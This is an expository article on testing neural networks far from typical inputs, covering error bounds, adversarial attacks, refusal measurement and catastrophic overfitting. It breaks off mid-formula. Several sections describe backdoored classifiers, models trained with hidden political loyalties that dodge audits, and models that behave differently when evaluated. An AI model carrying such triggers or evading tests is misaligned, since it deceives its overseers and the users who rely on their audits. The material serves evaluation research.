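# Evaluating neural network behaviour far from typical inputs and near safety boundaries

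## Typical inputs, distant inputs and the safety boundary

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which engineers set by training it on examples. Networks label photographs, steer vehicles and aircraft, and answer questions. Before people rely on a network, someone has to judge whether its behaviour is acceptable, usually by running it on inputs that resemble the training examples and counting the errors. This method poorly covers inputs unlike anything in the training data, and inputs where a small change makes acceptable behaviour unacceptable. The techniques for testing these two groups come from computer vision, control engineering, formal verification and work on language models, and share a few ideas.

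### Functions, gradients and training

The input to a network is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, sensor readings or codes that stand for pieces of text. The output is another list, usually of scores. An image classifier gives one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

Between input and output lie layers. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, write the step from layer k to layer k + 1 as

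x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = f⁽ᵏ⁾(W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾).

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), turning negative numbers into zero and leaving positive numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear f, any stack of layers would reduce to a single straight-line formula. A ReLU network is a patchwork of straight-line formulas that meet at bends.

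The gradient of an output is the list of its rates of change, one for each input number. With a single input, the gradient is the slope of the graph. If the gradient for one pixel is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.005, and by exactly 0.005 if the graph doesn't bend over that range.

Training adjusts the weights step by step, solely to reduce the network's errors on the examples. Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a distribution, a rule that gives every possible input (or range of inputs) a probability. Inputs in regions with almost no probability don't appear among the examples, so the network's output on them is a by-product of weights adjusted to fit other inputs.

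### What is far from what

A typical input is likely under the distribution from which the training or test examples were drawn. An out-of-distribution input is very unlikely or impossible under that distribution. For a classifier of handwritten digits, a photograph of a shoe is out-of-distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of digit images as a formula, so evaluators often take a second dataset and treat all of it as out-of-distribution.

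The safety boundary is the surface in input space that separates inputs on which the network behaves acceptably from those on which it does not. The margin is how far the network's output is from the value at which its behaviour becomes unacceptable, so it is measured in output space, unlike distance to the boundary, which is measured in input space.

The decision boundary of a classifier is a closely related but purely mathematical notion. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define it as the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the predicted class. A decision boundary becomes a safety boundary only after somebody has specified which answers are unacceptable for which inputs. In a self-driving car, for example, the boundary between pedestrians and shadows matters far more for safety than the boundary between two breeds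 of dog.

### A network with one input

A very small network makes these terms concrete. Let

f(x) = 1 − 2 max(0, x − 3),

and call the behaviour unsafe whenever f(x) is negative. The input x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so 99.87% of inputs fall below 3. For those inputs the ReLU term is zero and f(x) = 1. Above 3 the formula becomes f(x) = 7 − 2x, which drops by 2 for each unit of x and reaches zero at x = 3.5. That point is the safety boundary.

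| Input x | Output f(x), also the margin | Gradient | Distance to the boundary | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 0 | 9.5 | safe |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | safe |
| 2.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | safe |
| 3.4 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.1 | safe |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | unsafe |

If an evaluator measures the output and gradient at every input below 3, the results are always 1 and 0. A second network, g(x) = 1, has no unsafe inputs and gives exactly the same measurements, so testing below 3 cannot distinguish the dangerous function from the harmless one. The margin doesn't help either, because it is as wide at 2.9 as at 0. An evaluator who could read the weights would spot the bend immediately, but only because this network has a single ReLU unit. The example is contrived, since real networks are seldom flat over their typical inputs. But even when the slope varies, its value at one point does not determine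 how the network behaves beyond the next bend.

The table also shows that an input can be far from the data without being near the safety boundary. A draw as low as −6 occurs roughly once in a billion, yet −6 is the point in the table farthest from the boundary. Distance from the data depends on the input distribution, while distance from the boundary depends on the function and on what people have decided to call unsafe. If the same network received inputs centred on 3.4 instead of 0, f would be unchanged, but the boundary would run through the middle of its typical inputs.

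A local test supports a conclusion only about a small neighbourhood of chosen inputs, while a global test supports one about a whole stated region or distribution. This difference in scope matters in the same example, where the local claim that f is never negative within 1 of x = 0 is true, but the global claim that f is never negative between −4 and 4 is false.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, give the standard local statement for a classifier:

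for every x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε, the network gives x₀ the same class as x.

In one experiment, ten networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on test images was almost identical, averaging 99.47% with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. An automatic prover then checked 100 images per network, with the neighbourhood's radius ε, the largest change to any pixel value, set to 0.007. On average it proved that no boundary lay within the neighbourhood for 54% of the images, but the standard deviation between networks was 29 points. Some of the shortfall may come from the five-minute limit on each proof rather than from a nearby boundary. Even so, the spreads of 0.06 and 29 points suggest that networks with equal accuracy can have different boundaries, and Lee and colleagues make the same point in general terms.

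### An image classifier

For photographs, the boundary is very close to typical inputs. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The networks they studied had classified all 100 correctly. For each picture, they used an adversarial search, which uses optimisation instead of random sampling, to find the shortest change that altered the answer. A conventionally trained network's accuracy fell from 95% on unaltered pictures to 51% under changes of length 0.1, and to 2% at length 0.25.

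Length is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all 3,072 numbers in the picture, each of which runs from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly, moves each number by less than 0.002, about half the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can store. The distances are upper bounds, since a better search might find shorter ones. Training can move the boundary farther away. A second network, trained partly on altered pictures of this kind, started lower, at 91%, but still scored 80% at length 0.25.

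A network can be highly confident about the class of an image that is far from the data. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started from an all-black image, changed one random pixel value at a time, and kept a change only when it raised the network's confidence in a class chosen beforehand. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier of everyday objects, reached a median confidence of 98% after changes to about 1% of the pixels. To a person, the resulting images look like nearly blank squares with specks. High confidence means a wide margin, but as the one-input network shows, it does not determine how far the input is from the boundary.

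*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) measured how far inputs lay from the decision boundary of a small network trained on MNIST digits. Pictures of clothing, which are out-of-distribution for this network, were somewhat closer to the boundary than the digits were, at 4.77 units on average compared with 5.86. But the two ranges overlapped heavily, from 1.99 to 6.66 for clothing and from 2.69 to 7.49 for digits, so distance from typical inputs and distance from the boundary can't substitute for each other.

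### A controller

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had worked out the right advice for each situation and stored it in a very large table, which they then replaced with 45 small ReLU networks, together a thousandth of its size. Once a second, one of the networks receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and outputs one of five advisories: do nothing, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left or turn strongly right.

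The unacceptable event is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. No single advisory is unsafe in itself, so the behaviour under test is the whole flight that follows from a starting situation. The safety boundary separates the starting situations that lead to a near mid-air collision from those that don't. A natural margin is the closest approach minus 500 feet.

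The training ranges extend to a distance of 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles. An intruder ten times further away is outside those ranges and poses no immediate danger. The problems Bak and Tran found begin at the edge of the range and develop inside it. In one case, a faster intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving clear of its path, and the network commands a turn that takes the drone back into the intruder's way. This happened with perfect sensors, a drone that followed every advisory instantly and an intruder that flew straight.

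### A language model that should refuse

For a chat model, the unacceptable behaviour may be giving real help with a harmful request. Text is discrete, so evaluators can't measure a request's distance from a smooth safety boundary. Instead, they write pairs of similar requests, one that the model should answer and one that it should refuse. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses 1,539 prompts of each kind and separately measures how often a model fails to refuse harmful prompts and how often it needlessly refuses harmless ones. The separation matters because a model that refused everything would have a perfect score on the first measure.

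A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. The quantity to measure is therefore the elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows the behaviour in question. The boundary is wherever that probability crosses a level the evaluator chooses.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) suggests that the uncertain zone is narrow. It put 300 requests on sensitive topics to four large models and concluded that behaviour clusters into near-certain refusal and near-certain compliance, with sharp transitions. Almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but the design could hardly have produced such a rate. Each model gave about three answers per request, one to the original wording and one to each of two paraphrases, and three answers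 can only yield rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives a finer measurement, though only for four small open models. Each model answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, under different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words). For 88% to 93% of the requests, depending on the model, at least 16 of the 20 answers fell into the same category (refusal, partial answer or compliance). But for 18% to 28% of the requests, the 20 answers were not all in the same one. The answers do cluster, then, but the boundary between categories is blurred, partly by noise from the second language model that graded the answers.

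Requests in the blurred part can look ordinary. Gondil found an even split on only one request, a short question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in plain English about the chemical proportions in common explosives.

### What the evaluator has to fix first

These tests mean little until the evaluator has decided which behaviour is unacceptable, which inputs to consider, and how strong a claim the test should support. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) start from a safety property, a precise statement that a specific bad event will not happen. Where possible, they assign the property a number called robustness, which is large when the system stays well clear of the event, small when it comes close, and negative when the event occurs. Robustness is the same idea as the margin, applied to a whole course of events. The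 property must also specify how long it has to hold. Teuber and colleagues point out that a cruise control has to keep its distance however long the trip lasts, whereas many proofs about controllers cover only seconds.

Evaluators' claims vary in strength. They may say that failures were not found, happen rarely or never happen, and each claim requires different work. The first means that a search for failures, which Corso and colleagues call falsification, found none. The second is about probability and requires a distribution over inputs, while the third requires a proof. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, follows much the same division.

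The aircraft system shows how much the three can differ. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 collisions per batch. That supports "rarely" for encounters drawn evenly from the operating ranges. They ran another 100 batches in which the aircraft were closing vertically and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, so at least 93 of those batches had none. An evaluator who ran only one of those 93 batches could truthfully have reported "not found" about a system that does collide.

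They could prove that the drone would never collide with the intruder, but only under restricted conditions and only for a modified controller that rounds its inputs to a grid. The proof succeeded with the drone fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and also with the drone flying at any speed from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. When they lowered the speed range to 950–1,000, the proof failed, and they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

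## What a clean result on typical inputs shows

At least 93 of Bak and Tran's batches, each of 1.5 million aircraft encounters, contained no collision, even though collisions do occur with the system. A clean record therefore can't prove safety, but it does make high failure rates implausible, and a short calculation shows how high a rate must be to be implausible.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose an evaluator draws n inputs at random from some distribution, runs the network on each, and sees no failure. Let p be the probability that one random input causes a failure. If the draws are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

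(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure probability were higher than this, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used this rule to warn surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without any disasters. None of the published series of appendix and gall bladder removals they examined included a vascular injury that caused death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

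If a network passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, so the data are compatible with up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million tests if none fails, and more if any do. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating controllers that learn by trial and error, gives the sample sizes needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a controller fails in fewer than 5% of episodes. The evaluator needs 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do.

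3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate, not its likely value. If one network passes 100 tests and another passes 10,000, both without a failure, their bounds differ by a factor of 100 only because of the number of tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that upper bounds adopted out of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Drug regulators use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make those side effects look more common than they are.

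Still, the bound is cheap and needs very few assumptions. It holds for a network of any size, however nonlinear, because the calculation uses nothing but passes and failures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query a system, partly because queries are easy to repeat and give evidence about the actual system. The same random sample also measures everyday accuracy, which is what most users will experience. When test and use share a distribution, the bound applies to use as it stands. (Whether everyday accuracy also predicts accuracy on shifted inputs is an empirical question.)

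The assumption of random, independent draws does not hold for repeated answers to the same question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Asking the same 300 questions ten times gives 3,000 answers but still only 300 draws from that population.

Developers of AI agents usually fix each failure they find and then go on testing, so they want to know how likely the next session is to fail in a new way. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper bound on that probability which stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. Ordinary confidence bounds are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, because checking after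 every test gives the developer many chances to stop when the results happen to look good.

### Three reasons for a miss

Tests can miss a failure because there were too few of them, because conditions in use differ from those in testing, or because someone is deliberately looking for the failure. The one-input network f(x) = 1 − 2 max(0, x − 3) can illustrate all three.

The input lands in the unsafe region, above 3.5, about 2.3 times in 10,000, so a run of 1,000 random tests has a 79% chance of producing no failures. The evaluator would then report an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is correct but 13 times the actual rate. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require about 12,900 tests. Other methods can estimate such small probabilities with fewer runs.

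With language models, the number of answers per request can also be too small. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each of 313 harmful requests 25 times. Without a safety instruction, 277 requests produced no failure in the first five answers, but 21 of these produced at least one in the next 20. Five clean answers are weak evidence that a request's elicitation probability is low, because the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% for n = 5. With a safety instruction, 309 requests were clean after five answers, and only 2 of them failed later.

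Running more tests of the same kind makes up for a shortage of samples but not for a shift in the inputs. Suppose the mean of x moves from 0 to 2 once the network is in use. The failure probability rises to 6.7%, about 290 times what it was and 22 times the bound, although the network hasn't changed. If the evaluator had drawn from the new distribution, 44 tests would have given a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests drawn from a different distribution, but the extension covers known shifts, and an evaluator often doesn't know how the inputs in use will differ.

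Test and use can also differ in what counts as one attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several milestones. Evaluators place the agent just before each milestone and let it try a few times. If the agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones, the record is compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a success rate of about 9% at every milestone. At that rate, the probability of an unbroken run through all four is about 0.00006.

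If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports the claim that the risk of completion is at most 1% over up to 169 tries. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, it supports that claim for only 10 tries. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared starting points, and the tests do not check this.

The last reason tests on typical inputs can miss a failure is that someone may cause it deliberately. That person chooses the input instead of drawing it from a distribution, and anyone who enters x = 4 into the small network gets a failure every time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The bank checks the network's accuracy on typical applications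 and finds nothing wrong. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that approves any application after a tiny change, such as a different last digit in the loan amount. It sells customers the instructions for making that change. The paper proves that anyone can add such a backdoor to any classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

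Language models can also behave normally on typical inputs but differently under narrow conditions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions while behaving almost identically to the original models in ordinary chats. Auditors who did not know which politician the models favoured never detected the bias.

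### Two models with the same test record

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a theorem about the problem of shift in black-box evaluation, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. The theorem concerns two models, one safe and one unsafe, which give the same outputs except on a set of trigger inputs. A random test input is a trigger with probability at most ε (here a probability, not a neighbourhood radius). In use, an input is a trigger with probability at least δ, which is larger than ε. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the gap between the unsafe model's average loss on triggers and its average loss on other inputs. The tester has to estimate the average loss in use.

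With n independent test inputs, the chance that none is a trigger is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In that case the tester has the same record whichever model is under test, and so must give the same estimate for both. But the true losses in use are at least δL apart. Any single estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint for one of the models, where it is off by at least half the gap. If the two models are equally likely, that happens half the time. Half of half the gap is a quarter, so for at least one of the models

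average error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ,

however cleverly the tester analyses the results.

Suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs (ε) and 1 in 10 inputs in use (δ), and L is 1, meaning that the unsafe model always fails on triggers and never elsewhere. After 1,000 tests the error is at least 2.3 percentage points. If no test fails, the 3/n bound of 0.3% is still valid for inputs like the tests, but the failure rate in use could be 0 or 10%. Further tests make little difference until n approaches 1/ε, which is 10,000 here. For ε = 0.001, Srivastava calculates that it takes 1,000 queries on average to meet the first trigger and 2,996 to have a 95% chance of meeting one. The second figure is close to the 3,000 found by setting 3/n equal to ε.

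The theorem rests on the strong assumptions that the two models agree perfectly outside the trigger set and that the tester has no inputs from actual use. Srivastava also assumes that the models' outputs on triggers never coincide, but shows that a weaker version of the result holds without this assumption. The theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such models. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar but more general conclusion, that if a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being evaluated, a finite set of tests may fit several incompatible accounts of the model.

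Perfect agreement outside the trigger set matters most, as a comparison of f with the harmless network g(x) = 1 shows in the small example. If the tester records only "safe" or "unsafe", f and g differ only above 3.5, and 1,000 random tests have a 21% chance of telling them apart. But f starts to fall at 3, so a tester who records the output itself has a 74% chance of catching the difference with the same 1,000 inputs. Real failures may have similar warning signs, which a pass/fail record omits.

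### Choosing the queries

The theorem covers a tester who draws inputs at random. An adaptive tester uses earlier answers to choose each query, and can try inputs that would never appear in a random sample. To make the task as hard as possible, Srivastava places the triggers at random across the input space, so every new query hits one with probability ε, however the tester chooses it. The error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − nε).

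This bound contains ε where the earlier one had δ. Triggers scattered at random make up, on average, the same small share of inputs in use as in testing. With the numbers above, the guaranteed error drops from 2.3 percentage points to about 0.002. So this result doesn't rule out that an adaptive tester could detect large risks.

Srivastava uses cryptography to recover the large gap. Whoever runs the deployed system holds a secret key and can make every input a trigger, while no efficient tester without the key can find one. The construction relies on the standard but unproven assumption that certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It also requires that the tester cannot run the model's trigger-detection function, because a tester who could run it could produce triggers at will.

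Many failures are much easier to find. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that meets almost no snow in testing and then goes to a driver in a snowy region. A tester who thinks of snow can test for it directly, because snowy scenes aren't scattered at random through the space of road scenes or protected by a secret key. The 3/n bound no longer applies to such a test, because inputs chosen by hand or by a search are not a random sample. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that finding a failure shows that it is possible but not how often it happens, and that a search that finds none doesn't give a rate either.

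### Seeing inside the model

A tester who can read the model's activations might detect triggers without waiting for a failure. Srivastava analyses a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internals and flags inputs as triggers. Its quality γ is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. To estimate the loss in use to within a tolerance e, with a probability η of missing by more, it suffices to have

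(18/(γ²e²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from testing and as many from actual use. For γ = 0.8, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and η = 5%, that comes to about 62,000 of each.

Requiring inputs from actual use is a large concession, because a tester who had them and could judge the model's outputs would not need the probe. The tester could average the losses on about 740 of these inputs and get the same accuracy, by a standard inequality that Srivastava also uses. The probe's advantage is that it can count triggers among these inputs without anyone judging the outputs.

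*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes other uses for access to a model's internals. Testers can use gradients to search for failures far more efficiently than by trial and error, and if they have the weights, they can train the model a little further to check for dormant harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues also recommend access to the developer's documents and training data, which can show what earlier tests left out. In the snow example, a list of the places where the car had driven would probably be more useful than another thousand random tests.

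The measured benefits of access to a model's internals are uneven so far. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours and had an automated investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, look for them. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool, a black-box one in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations.

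Full access doesn't guarantee detection in theory either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that a backdoor can escape every efficient test even when the tester has all the weights and the training data. Their proof covers two simple kinds of learner, one of them a ReLU network with a single hidden layer.

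## Checking how far a linear approximation around an input holds

An evaluator who has a network's weights can compute the gradient at any input and use it to predict the output at other inputs without running the network on them. Fast searches for failures, estimates of the distance to the boundary and many explanations of individual decisions rely on these predictions. The predictions assume that the network is approximately linear around the input, and an evaluator can measure how far from the input this assumption holds.

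### The prediction and its error

Let f be one output of the network, x an input and δ a change to it. The local linear approximation, which mathematicians call a first-order Taylor approximation, is

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ.

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient at x, and the dot means multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of δ and adding up the results. The error is the gap between the actual and the predicted output:

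e(δ) = |f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ|.

If f is smooth, the error for a small step δ is about half of |δᵀHδ|, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes change. Doubling δ therefore roughly quadruples the error.

The approximation also lets us quickly estimate the distance to the safety boundary by dividing the margin by the length of the gradient. In the example f(x) = 1 − 2 max(0, x − 3), the estimate at x = 3.4 is 0.2/2 = 0.1, which is correct. At any input below 3, the gradient is zero and the estimate is infinite, even at 2.9, where the boundary is only 0.6 away.

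In a larger network the error can go the other way. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10 pictures and used numerical optimisation to find the closest boundary point to each picture. For pictures within 0.01 of the boundary, the linear estimate was about half the distance they found. For pictures further away it was up to 20 times too small, or more. (The optimiser can miss the closest point, so the true factors may be somewhat smaller.)

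Taking only the direction from the gradient, then running the network on points along that line until its answer changed, gave a much better estimate of the distance to the boundary. On average, the point where the answer changed was 1.06 times as far away as the closest boundary point found. For 7% of the pictures, however, the line left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

### Linear pieces

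In a ReLU network, an evaluator can calculate exactly where the linear prediction is free of error. Each hidden unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, so

f(z) = Vz + a

for every input z in the same linear piece as x. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out V and a explicitly: V is the product of the weight tables, with the rows of the switched-off units set to zero.

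The same formula describes the shape of the piece. Within it, hidden unit i receives vᵢ·z + aᵢ, where vᵢ and aᵢ are constants, and the unit switches where this expression is zero. That set is a flat face. The piece is therefore a polytope, a region with flat sides, and has at most as many faces as the network has hidden units. The distance from x to the face of unit i is

|vᵢ·x + aᵢ| / ‖vᵢ‖,

and the smallest of these distances is the radius within which the gradient at x is exact. The small example has one unit and one face, at 3, so the radius at x = 0 is 3. The boundary is half a unit beyond the face, where the gradient at 0 has no bearing on the output.

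Crossing a face switches only one unit, though, and in a network with thousands of them the slope may hardly change. The exact radius is then a very cautious figure, and the approximation may stay useful well beyond it. Networks with smooth activation functions, such as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's, have no linear pieces at all. (Some pieces of a ReLU network extend to infinity, which matters for inputs far from the training data.)

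### Measuring different directions

How far the approximation remains useful depends on the direction. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measured this for a small ReLU network trained on MNIST digits, using 50 images, five per class. For each image the authors computed the Jacobian, the table of gradients of all the values in the network's last hidden layer. A standard decomposition of this table sorts the directions in input space by how strongly the layer responds to them. They then moved the image along 100 of these directions and recorded the largest distance at which the true output and its linear prediction still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. (The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.)

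Before training, this distance was between 0.2 and 0.4 in all directions. After training, it was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and about 1.2 in the flattest. The threefold ratio is easier to interpret than the distances, because the paper rescales its directions in some experiments and does not state the unit for this one.

The result makes the approximation less useful near a boundary, since the sensitive directions are the ones most likely to lead there. The criterion is also lenient because it compares whole outputs rather than changes in output, so a prediction can pass while getting the change wrong. For example, if the output moves from (10, 0) to (10, 3) and the linear approximation predicts no change, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual outputs is still 0.96. In the flattest directions, the linear approximation always predicts almost no change, so some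 of the long range there may reflect outputs that changed too little to fail the test.

### FGSM and PGD

The standard tests of image classifiers under small changes also start from the linear approximation. They use the loss ℓ, the number that training reduces, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. If the loss were linear, it would rise most when every value moved by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its own gradient:

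δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. If the loss is linear, no permitted change raises it more than this one, which raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Tiny changes can matter because their effects add up across all the input values. With 3,072 values per picture, an average absolute gradient of 0.01 per value and ε = 8/255, the loss rises by about 0.96.

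Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ))),

where "clip" returns any entry that has left the range from −ε to ε to the nearest end of it. PGD can follow a curved loss where FGSM can't, but a search with N steps needs N gradient calculations.

PGD still depends on gradients. In the small example, with −f as the loss and changes of up to 1 allowed from a start at 2.9, neither method moves because the slope there is zero. If PGD starts instead from a random point within 1 of 2.9, it has a 45% chance of starting above 3. From there it moves to 3.9, where f is −0.8. Testers therefore usually restart PGD from several random points.

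### Catastrophic overfitting

In adversarial training, engineers attack each training picture and train the network on the result, so that it learns to withstand the attack. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report that training took 12 minutes with FGSM attacks and 69 minutes with PGD attacks. But the network trained with plain FGSM classified 85% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 0% under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

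In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked the failure while training ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at radius 8/255. For about the first 22 epochs (passes through the training data), the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%.

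They also measured how linear the loss was. Their gradient alignment is the average, over pictures x and random noise η, of

cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

where each entry of η is drawn evenly from the range −ε to ε. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the neighbourhood. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, so that gradients at neighbouring points were almost at right angles.

This explains why the FGSM score improved just as robustness vanished. Training lowers the loss only at the single point that FGSM produces. It can do this either by keeping the loss low across the whole neighbourhood or by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at x leads to a harmless corner of that neighbourhood. In the second case, FGSM no longer finds harmful changes, so the network passes the test more often and continues training on pictures that are no longer difficult. Because the test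 relies on the same linear assumption as the training, a high score alone doesn't show whether the network is robust or the gradient has become useless.

Very small networks can fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one layer of four filters, each a small pattern that the network compares with every patch of the picture. One filter became an edge detector that amplified small noise. When they set it to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters responsible for the failure in deep networks.

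Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested a popular remedy from Wong and colleagues, who had avoided the collapse by adding random noise before the FGSM step and attributed this to the variety of attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion pointed out that a random start also makes the total change smaller on average, about 7/255 per pixel value instead of 8/255. When they used a fixed step of 7/255 with no randomness, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start and well above the 36.4% with the full step. They stopped all three training runs early, before any collapse. At a radius of 10/255, training with a random start collapsed as well. Both results are consistent with a linear approximation whose error grows with distance from the input.

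### What later work found

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, directly measured the error e(δ) in the linear approximation of the loss, with δ set to the FGSM step. The error jumped when the network collapsed, but stayed negligible in a network trained with a multi-step attack. The collapsed network had 78.4% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

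A collapsed network can withstand an attack at one step size but fail at a smaller one. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM at other step sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The loss must therefore rise and then fall along the attack direction, so a test at only the largest radius would miss the peak.

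Repeating the step may not help if it is repeated too few times. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 100 batches (a batch is the group of pictures used for one weight update). Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0. After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD was 86%.

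There is some warning. In Teymourian and colleagues' run, gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another early sign, a few "attacked" pictures whose loss goes down instead of up. Teymourian and colleagues also derive what such alignment measures pick up. For a short step of size α in direction v, the cosine between the gradients at its two ends satisfies

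1 − cosine ≈ (α²/2) ‖h⊥‖²,

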